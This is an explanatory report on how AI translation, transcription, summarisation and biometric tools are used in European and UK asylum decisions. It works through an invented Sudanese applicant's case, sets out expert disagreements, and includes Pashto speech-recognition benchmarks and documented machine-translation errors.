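# AI translation, biometric scanning and human oversight in asylum decisions

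## How is an asylum claim decided, and where does AI come in?

Asylum is the protection that a state gives to people who cannot safely return to their own country. A person applies to a government authority, where an official called a caseworker interviews the applicant, judges how much of the account to accept, compares it with reports on conditions in the applicant's home country, and decides whether the person may stay. People who flee rarely carry documents that prove the danger they fled, so a claim can depend on a few hours of conversation, usually through an interpreter.

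European authorities have been adding software to this process for years, and did so faster after large numbers of people arrived in 2015, according to EuroMeSCo's *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?* (2025), a policy brief from a Euro-Mediterranean research network. Some of that software now uses artificial intelligence (AI) to translate speech, compare fingerprints and faces, estimate where a speaker comes from, or summarise an interview.

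### The legal test

EU law provides for two kinds of protection status, the first of which is refugee status. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)467* reproduces the definition of a refugee as a person outside their country who has a "well-founded fear" of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot turn to that country for protection or will not because of that fear. A fear is well founded when the facts support it. The caseworker considers what would happen to the person on return, and past persecution is evidence of that.

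According to the European Parliament's summary of the rule, subsidiary protection is for people who fall outside that definition but face a real risk of serious harm if they go back. The harm usually comes from war. In December 2023 the French asylum court found the violence in most of Haiti so intense that civilians from there could qualify without showing an individual risk.

Non-refoulement, the rule that a state may not return anyone to a place where they face persecution or serious harm, underlies both. It applies at the border and after a refusal. The benefit of the doubt allows a caseworker to accept a statement that the applicant cannot document, provided that the applicant has made a real effort to support the claim and the rest of the account is coherent and plausible. EuroMeSCo lists the benefit of the doubt among the core asylum principles that AI tools could undermine.

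### One claim, from registration to appeal

Halima, an invented applicant, is 26 and comes from Darfur in western Sudan. (Sudanese nationals lodged about 18,000 applications in Europe in 2025, a new high.) She belongs to the Zaghawa, a people who live on both sides of the Sudan-Chad border, and speaks their language at home and Arabic elsewhere. She has no passport. She says militiamen killed her brother because of the family's ethnic group. She reached an EU country by sea.

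Since June 2026, the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of new laws, has governed the next steps. Officials have seven days to screen Halima, checking her identity, her health, and any vulnerability or security risk. She then makes her application, the authority registers it, and she formally lodges it. During this process, someone has to write her name in Latin letters. An Arabic name can have several Latin spellings, so one person can look like two in the files. Some member states use AI to transliterate names, as Dumbrava (2025) reported for the European Parliament's research service in *Artificial intelligence in asylum procedures in the EU*.

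Officials also take Halima's fingerprints and a facial image and compare them with Eurodac, the EU's asylum and migration database. Matching software identifies a person: it looks for an earlier record of the same fingers or face. A match may show that Halima has already applied in another country, which matters for deciding which state must examine her claim. It is no evidence either way about Darfur. The agency that runs the EU's large databases has been building a shared biometric matching service as part of a wider structure that will include Eurodac, according to EUAA's *Common migration and asylum information systems and digital innovation in 2024*. (The EUAA is the European Union Agency for Asylum, which supports national authorities and publishes most of the comparative data on them.)

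Without a passport, Halima may have trouble showing that she comes from the Sudanese side of the border. In such cases, some authorities use dialect recognition software, which analyses a recording of the applicant's speech and estimates the region where people speak that way. EUAA's *Digital Transformation of Asylum and Reception Systems* (2025) describes the CELIA project in the Netherlands, which uses AI in this way for some applicants. The software infers a fact about Halima that no database holds, as would software that estimates an applicant's age.

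The personal interview is the centre of the procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024) distinguishes an admissibility interview, on whether the state should examine the claim, from a substantive interview on the claim itself. In *Asylum interviews* (2025), the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, instructs staff conducting substantive interviews to ask open, focused questions, to draw out the evidence and test it, and to let the claimant explain anything that looks implausible or inconsistent. If Halima gives two dates for her brother's death, the interviewer should ask her why. The interpreter may have caused the discrepancy, since every question and answer passes through that person.

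Interpreters for smaller languages can be hard to find, and several governments want to use software to help. Czechia has amended its asylum law to let the interior ministry use a "technical interpretation device" in real time, and machine translation for documents that arrive without an official translation. Austria is working on a speech-to-text and translation tool for asylum interviews, and Portugal is developing translation and interpretation software.

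Officials then make a record of what Halima said. The Pact requires member states to make an audio recording, according to EMN Belgium (2025), the Belgian branch of the European Migration Network. Officials also produce a written report or transcript. The EUAA reported that the Finnish Immigration Service has studied automatic transcription for the minutes, partly because interviewers who see the text immediately can clear up misunderstandings while the applicant is still in the room. Applicants need some chance to correct the record. The EU's earlier procedural rules, in the chapter *Basic Principles and Guarantees*, required states to inform the applicant of the record's content and ask her to confirm it, unless a recording was available as evidence on appeal. In Finland, the applicant and her representative get two weeks to comment if nobody went through the whole record with her on the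 spot.

Transcription tools handle language, and summarising tools prepare text. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office has used its Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool to summarise interview transcripts since April 2026.

ACS runs on a large language model, a system that engineers train on large amounts of text and that generates new text in answer to a prompt. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

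p(next token | all tokens so far)

The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings, often billions, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in human writing. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that people rate well. To get a summary, a user puts the transcript into the prompt, and the model generates new sentences about it. Nothing in this basic procedure checks those sentences against the transcript, so a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a right one. The choice of token also commonly involves some chance, so two summaries of the same interview can differ.

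If the caseworker accepts that Halima is Zaghawa and from Darfur, they next look at what happens to Zaghawa there now. They use country information, which specialist units compile and sometimes gather on missions abroad. This information goes out of date quickly. When the Assad government fell in December 2024, most European asylum authorities stopped deciding Syrian claims until they knew more about conditions there.

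Belgian country information staff have had training in writing prompts, and they use AI for research, summaries and footnotes. France is piloting document search but rules out using the tools to draft decisions. British caseworkers have the Asylum Policy Search tool (APS), which produces text about policy and country conditions. The digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the Home Office uses APS and ACS in every asylum decision. These tools all find or prepare text, whereas a Finnish project called ENNACOI aims to anticipate changes in the number of applicants so that the country information service can prepare.

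The caseworker then assesses credibility, deciding which parts of the account to accept as true. Silence can hurt an applicant, but the Home Office warns its staff that people may be unable to speak about sexual violence or torture in an interview and may tell a doctor or support worker instead, so a late disclosure does not automatically count against them. The EUAA's examples of digital projects in 2025 include no tool that scores an applicant's truthfulness. Software from the earlier stages still matters, because the caseworker may be weighing a machine-translated answer against a dialect result. Dumbrava also lists case matching, which looks for earlier files that resemble the new one. A caseworker could use the resemblance to decide similar cases consistently, or could take it as a sign that the applicant had copied someone else's story.

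If the caseworker accepts that the militia would target Halima because she is Zaghawa, she is a refugee, since the law counts ethnic group under race. If the caseworker believes only that she comes from a place of indiscriminate violence, she may get subsidiary protection. If the caseworker does not believe she comes from Sudan, they will probably refuse her claim, even if the reports on Darfur are accurate.

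She can appeal a refusal to a court or tribunal. Her lawyer will need the interview record and the country sources, and a mistake in the record may carry over into the appeal. Judges can also seek evidence that the caseworker never had. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a court must be able to order a medical examination if it finds one necessary or relevant. AI has a small role at this stage too. The Belgian appeal court for immigration cases is testing an AI-powered search system that helps its staff find information for their decisions.

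### From clerical help to an autonomous decision

These tools can be ranked by how much of the caseworker's judgment they affect. On this four-step scale, every step but the last is decision support.

| Step | What the system does | Examples | What the caseworker still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Handles names, references and planning | Name transliteration, automatic footnotes, forecasts of applicant numbers | Gathers and judges all the evidence |
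| Preparing evidence | Produces or selects material about the applicant or the country | Machine translation, transcription, fingerprint and face matching, dialect recognition, case matching, document search, summaries | Checks the material and judges the claim |
| Recommending an outcome | Proposes an answer | GeoMatch, for housing placements only | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Autonomous decision | Grants or refuses protection status | None in the EUAA's overviews | Nothing |

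GeoMatch, a Dutch tool, is the closest thing to a recommendation system in the EUAA's 2025 overview. It is used only after people have been granted protection, to match them with municipalities where they are likely to do well. According to the overview, most countries were at an early stage of using AI in their reception systems or did not use it there at all, and case officers made the individual decisions.

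Some of these placements are debatable. Transcription belongs with evidence, although it resembles typing, because the caseworker and perhaps a judge will later rely on the transcript. Undark's opinion article *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees* (2026) makes the same point about summaries and policy search, which become part of how officials read a claim even in a supporting role. The line between evidence and recommendation can also blur in a particular case. If Halima's nationality is the only point in dispute, a dialect result that points to Chad comes close to settling her claim, although nobody used the software to recommend an outcome.

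The table is probably incomplete. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) has written that there is "limited knowledge and awareness" of the AI tools that member states are testing or using to support these decisions, including tools that assess whether a person poses a security or health risk. This lack of knowledge is awkward because the EU AI Act classes AI in asylum and migration as high-risk. The FRA is now studying the tools.

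### The caseload

People lodged 822,000 applications for protection in the EU, Iceland, Liechtentein, Norway and Switzerland in 2025, according to EUAA's *Asylum Report 2026* (2026). That was a fifth lower than in 2024 and the lowest total since 2021. About 15% were repeat applications from people who had already received a final decision in the same country, which leaves roughly 700,000 first-time applications.

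Authorities issued almost 874,000 first-instance decisions, the most since 2017, but still ended the year with 863,000 cases waiting, about a year's work at that pace. The number waiting had dropped by about 13%, which the EUAA attributes mainly to fewer people applying. In Italy, the queue grew despite a record number of decisions. A rise in appeals also kept the total number of cases pending across all levels high.

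Authorities have limited time to decide asylum claims. The Pact allows 12 weeks for the asylum procedure at the border. The Court of Justice has ruled that, in the ordinary procedure, a state may extend its time limit when applications jump within a short period, but not when numbers rise gradually and it has a backlog or too few staff. Authorities must therefore hire more people or spend less staff time on each claim. Much of that time goes on tasks that have to be done anew for every applicant: interpreting, typing up, reading a long transcript and searching for the right country report. Language tools are meant to shorten these tasks.

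The European Commission's January 2026 strategy, quoted in European Student Think Tank's *Automating Asylum* (2026), calls for tools to improve the "quality, consistency and timeliness" of decisions. Consistency is a reasonable goal because two caseworkers may judge similar accounts differently, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a tool can make the same mistake in every file.

Authorities have also sped up their work without AI. The Belgian asylum office reorganised some of its staff into more flexible teams, and its evaluation found them 10–20% more efficient with no loss of quality. Spain cut its pending cases partly by using decision templates for certain nationalities. The Spanish refugee organisation CEAR objected that officials had not always adapted those decisions enough to the individual applicant.

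## What do experts expect AI to do in asylum procedures?

Most of the officials and researchers writing on the subject expect AI to take over translating, transcribing, searching country reports and shortening files. They disagree about whether it does this work well enough for an asylum office to rely on it, and about who would gain from the time it saves.

Experts' views come from interviews, focus groups, official strategies, a parliamentary report and legal analysis. None of these sources is a survey of a representative sample or a panel forecast of how likely asylum offices are to adopt a given tool by a given year. They are good evidence of which positions people hold and why, but they don't show how many people hold each one. Some come from organisations with a stake in the answer. For example, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR (2025), ends its AI strategy by asking partners for money and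 technical help.

Better evidence may come from FRA's *Use of artificial intelligence in asylum and immigration procedures*, a project that also covers visas, residence permits and returns.

### The Austrian study

Angelika Adensamer, who studies state surveillance, and Laura Jung, who studies how technology and political order affect each other, spent a year mapping the AI tools that Austrian asylum authorities use or may later use. They describe the findings of their project, AISYL ("Artificial Intelligence in the Austrian Asylum System"), in *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog.

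In *Zukunft des Asylverfahrens?*, Langthaler (2025) interviewed two researchers about their methods. They began with focus groups of people who advise asylum seekers, including staff of the charity Caritas, because they were writing a handbook for such advisers. They then interviewed specialists on machine translation, dialect recognition, the EU's large databases and other technologies, and spoke to the Austrian unit that compiles country information. They learned most of what they found out about official use of these technologies from the interior ministry's answer to a formal request for information.

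That answer mainly described the use of AI for country research. Staff of the Austrian asylum office use commercial products such as Perplexity and Copilot to look for country information, draft translations and edit documents. The office was also testing a chatbot based on its own country database. Advisers in the focus groups said that Austrian border guards use translation software to communicate with migrants. The government has announced plans for dialect recognition and for AI analysis of data from applicants' phones. Adensamer and Jung also discussed more distant ideas, such as lie detectors, automated risk assessment and chatbots that would question applicants.

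They concluded that the risks "consistently outweigh the potential benefits". They judged translation and text processing most favourably, writing that these tools meet pressing needs and may give limited support if people supervise them carefully. But they also called the tools too unreliable or too intrusive for a fair asylum procedure.

Jung told Langthaler that she and Adensamer could not recommend any tool without reservation, but that in some areas the need is so great that a tool can make a useful contribution, for advice organisations as well as for the authorities. They advise using translation software only when absolutely necessary and never relying on the result when much is at stake. A rough translation may be good enough to tell an asylum seeker where she can see a doctor, but not to show that she gave two different dates for her brother's death.

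The study is a useful inventory, but its method could not produce an error rate. Adensamer and Jung cite a finding that leading commercial models gave false information in up to 80% of answers, but that maximum is a poor guide to how often a particular tool errs on asylum files. The list of people they gave Langthaler includes many advisers and academics but no applicants or caseworkers who decide claims, so "outweigh" is the considered judgment of two researchers after many conversations. That judgment may also date quickly. Jung said that translation and text tools were improving from month to month, and that the same project two years later would probably reach quite different results.

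### The case for limited support

Supporters of these tools usually first cite the shortage of people who speak the applicant's language. In Iraq, UNHCR is building a language model to help transcribe interviews in Sorani Kurdish, which has little digital text or speech for training software. Adensamer and Jung accept this part of the argument. They write that translation software is fast and cheap, and that people often need it urgently because no interpreter is there.

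UNHCR, which decides refugee status itself in some countries, conducts about 25,000 interviews a year for that purpose, each lasting three hours on average. It also estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 hours a year, or about one hour per interview at most. That seems modest enough to be plausible, but it is still a projection. A transcription tool would have to handle several languages at once, mixed recording equipment and uneven sound quality, all of which UNHCR lists as technical problems.

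UNHCR also expects better records and better rapport between interviewer and applicant, especially when they discuss sensitive matters. An interviewer who isn't typing can pay attention to the applicant, even if AI saves no time.

Wolfgang Salm, an IT expert on the board of the Austrian refugee organisation asylkoordination, made a related argument from the applicant's side when he joined the Langthaler interview. In Austrian appeal hearings, the official record is only a summary and doesn't always match what the judge, the appellant and the interpreter said. Salm would add an AI transcript to the file alongside the official record, so that the appellant has more material if the case goes to a higher court. Supplementing a poor record this way carries less risk than replacing a good one, but Salm still considers text-generating models rather dangerous. He mentioned that ChatGPT had described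 him as a German comedian.

Applicants might also get their answers sooner. UNHCR is developing a tool to find where cases get stuck between interview, transcription, assessment and review. It uses process mining, which reconstructs how cases move through an office from the records they leave in its computer systems. A manager might use it to find that files in one language wait for months because the office has too few interpreters. According to its website, UNHCR does not aim to automate eligibility decisions with this tool, and it is exploring similar ones for national asylum systems. Such a tool could shorten the wait without giving caseworkers any information about the applicant.

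The most ambitious plans are in the European Commission's *European Asylum and Migration Management Strategy* (2026), which was published on 29 January 2026 and covers five years. EU law required the Commission to draw up a long-term migration strategy, according to ECRE, an alliance of European refugee organisations. By the end of the five years, the Commission wants member states to use digital case management systems for asylum, with AI tools to speed up the procedures. The strategy lists interpretation, translation, transcription and the analysis of country information as possible uses, along with managing workflow and checking whether applicants' forms are complete.

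The Commission said it would set up a Forum for AI on Migration during 2026. The Forum will explore how best to use AI in asylum, migration and border management, identify possible uses, and prepare an operational plan for deploying the tools. The Commission links this work to the requirements of the AI Act. The plan assumes there will be tools to deploy, although the Commission calls the opportunities "still unexplored" and its passage on asylum procedures gives no estimate of hours saved or mistakes made.

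Dumbrava also lists fairer, more consistent decisions and less pressure on national asylum systems among the benefits supporters hope for. *Artificial intelligence and migration* (Honkonen, 2025) presents a draft resolution from the migration committee of the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The draft accepts that AI may in some cases be safer and more effective than human judgment alone because it leaves less room for human error. Even then, the committee wants AI to "support – not replace" human decisions.

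The committee attached many conditions. It said authorities should assess a system's effects on human rights before deploying it and test it for bias afterwards. People should verify any AI-generated evidence, and applicants should be able to challenge that evidence before a judge, with legal aid for disputes about algorithms. Meeting these conditions would take money and staff time, which the promised savings would have to cover.

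According to Honkonen, the committee adopted the draft unanimously in June 2025 after hearing academics and officials from bodies including UNHCR and the agency that runs the EU's databases. Adensamer and Jung also interviewed one of those academics, Niovi Vavoula, who works on EU databases. There are still few experts on asylum AI, so two reports may agree partly because they consulted the same people.

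### Where support ends

Nearly everyone in this debate uses the word "support", but they disagree on what it covers. The Council of Europe committee wants to prohibit automated credibility assessments, emotion recognition, and risk profiling based on nationality or ethnicity, arguing that they lack scientific validity and violate human rights law. Yet in the explanatory part of the committee's report, Honkonen writes that "reliable and accountable AI-supported credibility assessments" are needed because identity and origin are difficult to verify.

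Perhaps he means that software may supply evidence, such as a dialect result, while a person judges credibility, but the report doesn't say so. A ministry could cite one passage to justify buying software that spots contradictions in interviews, and opponents of the purchase could cite the other.

UNHCR faces a similar problem with its own policy. One of its officials told the committee in March 2025 that the agency does not use AI to determine or review refugee status. However, its strategy includes models to detect anomalies in registration, aid and resettlement data, partly to identify people who misrepresent their circumstances. The stated purpose is to get aid to those who need it. But an anomaly flag is a reason to doubt someone, and if one from registration stayed in the file, an official could read it later while judging that person's account. Whether this counts as support would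 depend on who sees the flag and what they do with it.

### The case against support tools

Open Rights Group, a campaign group that reported on the Home Office's use of ACS and APS, has objected to tools that clearly count as support in the usual sense. A legal opinion it commissioned concluded that some aspects of the UK government's use of AI in asylum cases are likely unlawful, Undark reported. A government can respond by changing how it uses a tool, but the opinion becomes an argument for switching the tool off if no change would make its use lawful, or if officials can't yet show that one would. Mona Hedaya, who wrote the Undark article, fears that categories and scores will come to stand in for people's lives, but she does not think governments should abandon digital systems.

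Suspending a tool is different from banning it, and makes sense when nobody outside the authority knows whether the tool is safe. Jung told Langthaler that Red Cross staff had explained to her how closely they control their own use of AI, but she did not know whether the Austrian asylum office planned similar checks. Honkonen's committee asks for an impact assessment before deployment. An authority that took this seriously would have to suspend any tool it had introduced without an assessment, at least until it had completed one.

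A ban is justified only if a system has a fault that testing and repair can't remove. On Verfassungsblog, Adensamer and Jung come close to alleging such a fault in large language models. Asylum law requires decisions that give reasons and that a court can review, but they argue that it is often impossible to trace how a model arrived at an answer or why it stressed one piece of information over another. If caseworkers paste the model's text into a file without marking it, the applicant can't tell which parts of the reasoning came from a machine.

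A fairly simple remedy for that last problem is to label the text and keep the sources. Jung distinguished between kinds of tool here. A mistake that a model introduces into country information appears in the written decision, where a lawyer can find it and respond. But if a neural network flags someone as a security risk, nobody may be able to say which combination of data produced the flag. Her argument supports a much stricter rule for risk scores than for summaries.

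Salm replied that legal advisers already lack the time to check country information. An AI system can quickly draw on a great many sources, and each one adds to the checking. Lawyers may therefore miss mistakes they could find with enough time, and the time the authority saves may mean more work for the applicant's side.

The remaining argument concerns how governments will use the tools, so a low error rate would not answer it. Adensamer and Jung point to faster border procedures, to Germany and Austria resuming deportations to unsafe countries, and to attempts to move asylum processing outside the EU. They write that in this climate, tools sold as improving efficiency may help to weaken asylum itself. Adensamer told Langthaler that technology might help to correct bad practice if there were a strong political will to do so.

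### Agreement and dispute

| Who | Uses they accept or propose | What they rule out or restrict | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Translation, transcription, country information, case management, checking forms | Uses that breach the AI Act | Expected gains in speed and quality |
| UNHCR | Transcription, legal research, finding delays | Automated eligibility decisions | Projected savings and its own projects |
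| Honkonen | Administrative help, including interview summaries, with human verification | Automated credibility assessment, emotion recognition, profiling by nationality or ethnicity | Hearings with academics and officials |
| Adensamer and Jung on Verfassungsblog | Translation and text processing, in limited cases | Reliance on machine translation when much is at stake | Interviews, focus groups and the ministry's answer |

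None of the experts proposes that a system should decide who gets protection. Adensamer named automated decisions as her worst case, and warned that people may come to accept them because tax offices have used them for years. Salm was more relaxed about routine matters such as renewing residence permits, which he said Norway has done automatically for several years with good results. He would not object to similar automation elsewhere as long as people can follow how it reaches a result. A renewal mostly involves checking facts that are already in official databases, which is different from deciding whether to believe Halima about the militia.

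The camps also agree that the tools make mistakes and need human supervision. Dumbrava observes that the risks depend on the type of application, its role in the procedure and how decision-makers interact with it. Much of the disagreement between the camps is over facts about these three factors.

Jung and Adensamer said dialect recognition works less well for people from minorities, who may also be more likely to face persecution. If they are right, a good average score could hide poor results for the applicants who most need protection. Supporters of these tools would have to show error rates for each language and group.

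Experts also differ on whether checking is worth the effort. UNHCR hopes to save up to one hour on a three-hour interview. Checking the transcript against the full recording at normal speed would take three hours, so the plan works only if staff can check selectively, or correct the text during the interview, without missing important mistakes. British trials found that AI saved caseworkers time, but this does not show that they caught its errors.

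A third dispute is about what AI should be compared with. Honkonen, thinking of human error, writes that AI may sometimes do better than people alone, while Adensamer and Jung compare software with a human translator who understands the context. Both comparisons are reasonable, but for different authorities. An authority with a competent interpreter and a full record could lose accuracy by switching to software, while one with neither might gain some. To find out, researchers would have to give the same interviews to the software and to the people it would assist or replace, and count the mistakes of each.

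Caseworkers could spend the hours AI saves on harder claims, or their managers could raise weekly decision targets. Frida Alizadeh Westerling, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, told the Council of Europe committee that current tools mostly serve institutional priorities such as efficiency, sometimes at the expense of applicants' rights. Jung agreed that AI could help people and speed up their cases, but said that evidently no one was developing it for that purpose. The Commission says that it wants high-quality decisions as well as quick ones. Its Forum could make quality easier to check by asking authorities to publish how many decisions the courts overturn before and after each tool is introduced, although changes in the law or in who applies would also affect those numbers.

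## Can machine translation be relied on in an asylum interview?

Translation software translates simple messages well in many languages. An asylum interview is harder because the applicant speaks freely, often about violence, and the outcome can depend on who did something or in which month it happened. Many applicants speak languages with little digital text or speech, and for those languages published tests don't support relying on software in an interview. EU law also entitles the applicant to an interpreter.

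### From speech to the record

Most speech translation systems first turn the applicant's speech into text (speech recognition), then translate the text and display the translation or read it aloud. The interviewer or another program turns the result into the written record. Some systems skip the transcript and translate the sound directly into text, which leaves no written original for a bilingual reader to check.

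A speech recogniser divides the recording into short slices and estimates which letters or words best fit the sounds. It works best on speech that resembles its training recordings, so an unfamiliar dialect, a noisy fan or a distant microphone makes mistakes more likely. If Halima uses an Arabic phrase in a Zaghawa sentence (code-switching), a recogniser set to Zaghawa will write down the nearest Zaghawa words. If the name of her village never appeared in the training text, the recogniser may assign a higher probability to a common word that sounds similar.

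The translation model then generates the new text token by token, as ACS does with a summary. Errors often occur where one language marks something that the other leaves out. Many languages drop pronouns and mark the person on the verb, and dialects can do this differently. In Tunisia *niktib* means "I write", but in Cairo it means "we write". Calendars cause a similar problem. The Afghan year 1403 ran from March 2024 to March 2025, so a translator who hears only the year has to pick one of two Western years or ask for the month.

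Words for family members are risky to machine-translate because people use them loosely. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of the Guardian's 2023 reporting on US asylum cases, reports that a woman used a colloquial expression for her abusive father, the translation rendered it as "boss", and the authorities dismissed her application.

Many systems also translate between two smaller languages by going through English, because far more training text pairs each of them with English than with the other. Arabic and Swedish both have separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but English uses "uncle" for both. Software translating from Arabic to Swedish through English loses the distinction and then has to guess which Swedish word to use. Each step also adds its own mistakes. If each step preserved the decisive detail 95% of the time, and the mistakes were unrelated,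 the two together would preserve it about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

At the output step, the applicant needs to understand the question. Someone who can't read can't use a screen, and a synthetic voice may mispronounce a key word. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) screened synthetic Pashto voices by playing them to a speech recogniser and counting its errors. In some of the results, the recogniser got roughly 20–26% of words wrong on synthetic speech, compared with 33–35% on recordings of real people. This test is useful for weeding out bad voices, but it doesn't measure whether a frightened person from Kandahar would understand the question.

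The record comes last, and a reader of the file usually sees only the translation. If the translation is fluent, the reader can't tell from it that the applicant said something else.

### How a name becomes a contradiction

Suppose Halima's brother was named Ramadan, which is a man's name as well as a month, and the militiamen killed him in November 2024. She gives that date when she registers her claim. In the interview she says in Arabic, "They killed my brother Ramadan."

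The recogniser transcribes every word correctly. The translation model treats Ramadan as the month, adds a preposition, and produces "They killed my brother in Ramadan." In 2024 the month of Ramadan fell in March and April, so the file now contains two dates about seven months apart.

The interviewer notices the contradiction and rightly raises it with Halima. EU law entitles her to explain contradictions, and the Home Office warns its staff that a refusal on credibility grounds may be flawed if they never put the contradiction to the claimant. The interviewer asks, "Did your brother die in Ramadan?" If the software drops the preposition when translating back into Arabic, Halima hears something like "Did your brother Ramadan die?" and says yes. The record then shows that she confirmed the wrong month when given a chance to correct it.

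A more open question, such as "When did he die?", might have exposed the mistake. But repeating a question through the same software is a weak check, because one misreading can affect both the question and the answer. An Arabic interpreter would probably have asked whether she meant the month or her brother's name.

The example is invented, but translators have described this type of error in US asylum papers. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation report carried by TRT World in 2023, they described names turned into months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns.

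### How well software recognises Pashto

Pashto has 60–80 million speakers, many of them in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but for most of its history in computing it had hardly any open speech data. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes how volunteers built a collection from nothing to 147 hours, with 1,483 contributors. They had to choose sentences that covered eight consonants missing from Arabic and Persian keyboards. People typing informally often drop or replace those letters, so models trained on such text have the same gap.

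The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that nobody said. Rahman (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, measured it on two public test sets. FLEURS contains 512 recordings of people reading prepared sentences in controlled conditions. The Common Voice 24 set has 13,643 clips that volunteers read aloud on their own devices. Seven of the fifteen models he tested give a fair picture:

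| Model | Preparation for Pashto | Error rate, FLEURS | Error rate, Common Voice 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | None beyond general training | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| MMS-1B | None beyond general training | 43.8% | 62.3% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | None beyond general training | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| OmniASR | None beyond general training | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| ps_base_l1 | Extra training on Common Voice | 59.0% | 35.0% |
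| pashto-asr-v3 | Extra training on FLEURS | 35.4% | 32.5% |
| w2v-b2-aug | Extra training on FLEURS with added noise and speed changes | 35.1% | 35.1% |

Even the best of these models got about one word in three wrong. Whisper, a widely used family of models from OpenAI, did far worse. The large-v3 version wrote 99% of its FLEURS output without any of the letters that distinguish Pashto from Arabic, Dari or Urdu, though the Arabic script would look plausible to an official who can't read Pashto. Rahman had to force the model to treat the recordings as Pashto, because it almost always misidentifies the language otherwise.

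Developers reported much lower error rates. The published rate for ps_base_l1 was 14%, on a test set taken from the same collection as its training data. Its error rate was 35% on a later release of that collection and 59% on FLEURS. The published rate for pashto-asr-v3 was also about 14%, but the model got more than one word in three wrong. Rahman suspects that someone had reported the share of wrong characters as the share of wrong words.

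Both test sets consist of people reading aloud, whereas asylum applicants speak spontaneously in interviews. Rahman notes that in comparable languages, error rates are 30–80% higher on spontaneous speech than on read speech. Applying that increase to the 35.4% error rate gives a projected rate of 46–64%, though no spontaneous Pashto test set exists to check it. The test sets also mix dialects in unknown proportions, so these figures don't show how accurate the software would be for a speaker of Waziri Pashto.

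All these models are free to download, and some were several years old when Rahman tested them, so a current commercial system may well do better. An authority would need its scores on recorded interviews, separately for each language and main dialect. The Pashto figures don't show how well a system would handle Dari, Tigrinya, Somali, Kurdish or Haitian Creole. Dari, for example, is a form of Persian, and much more digital text is available for it than for Pashto. Kurdish has varieties that differ a good deal from one another, which makes speech recognition harder.

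### Why a good average isn't enough

A word error rate counts every word equally, so missing "not" counts the same as missing "well". At an error rate of 5%, far better than anything in the table, a thousand-word account would contain about 50 mistakes. If mistakes fell at random, only about 60% of ten-word sentences would be free of errors (0.95^10). At an error rate of 35%, roughly 1% would be. Real mistakes cluster, so the actual share of error-free sentences is higher, but they cluster around unfamiliar names and places, and asylum interviews are full of these.

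Translation scores have the same weakness. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, tested whether readers of a machine translation can tell who is who. They had four language models translate 360 short English texts, each about a single person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, then asked native speakers how many people each translation mentioned. If a model changed "her career" to "his career" halfway through, readers counted two people instead of one.

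They compared the counts with scores from COMETQE, a program that estimates translation quality without a correct translation for comparison. EuroLLM had the best or joint-best score in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77–81% of the time. Readers of Gemma 3's translations counted correctly 87–89% of the time, although it scored slightly lower in each language. An authority choosing between the two by COMETQE score would have picked EuroLLM, whose translations more often made one person seem like two.

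In a second experiment, seven AI players in a strategy board game negotiated by message, some in English and others in German, French or Arabic, with a model translating between them. The model turned "disarmament" into "armament" in 46 messages. The translation quality score was almost unrelated to this error, with a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Yet the score fell steeply when the model added a harmless opening phrase such as "here is the translation" (a correlation of −0.93). The score also fell when translations got four-digit numbers such as years wrong, so it could help to catch some bad dates.

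The study used small and medium-sized open models, and its counting test translated from English into the other languages, the direction of the interviewer's questions. Its error rates therefore don't show how often software would garble Halima's answers. But in asylum interviews too, software that translates well in general can get wrong the particular fact someone needs. A useful asylum test would fail any sentence in which the translation changed one of the details that decide claims (names, dates, numbers, negation, family relations, and who did what to whom).

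### The American cases

Most of the evidence of harm comes from US reports published in 2023, before the current generation of language models. Ariel Koren founded Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the group had "countless examples" of such harm. In one, a translation app kept breaking down and the lawyers ran out of time, so they missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse. Koren also described serious problems in Haitian Creole cases.

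The figure people remember from these reports comes from one translator with the collective, who estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. His estimate, relayed by Koren, is not reliable evidence about Afghan cases in general. People call in a human translator partly because something has already gone wrong, so problems are probably more common in his cases than in Afghan cases overall.

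TRT World's report on a Brazilian man it calls Carlos is more informative because it traces the error to the court. Carlos, who couldn't read, spent six months in immigration detention after fleeing gangs. He filled out his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet linked to a translation app. The form that went to the court had the wrong city and state and put sentences back to front. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, thinks the mistakes led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. He was free by May 2020. Carlos needed someone to read the form back to him, since Brazilian Portuguese already has plenty of training text and more data alone would not have prevented the errors.

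Another case, cited more widely, is a good example of how small a harmful translation error can be. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a commentary in which an Afghan woman loses her claim because software changed "I" to "we". In *Machine Translation at the Border*, the same change makes officials believe that several people have filed one application. Mohammed and colleagues cite the case as the reason for their counting test. All these accounts seem to come from the same few news reports from 2023, so the repetition adds no evidence of how common the error is.

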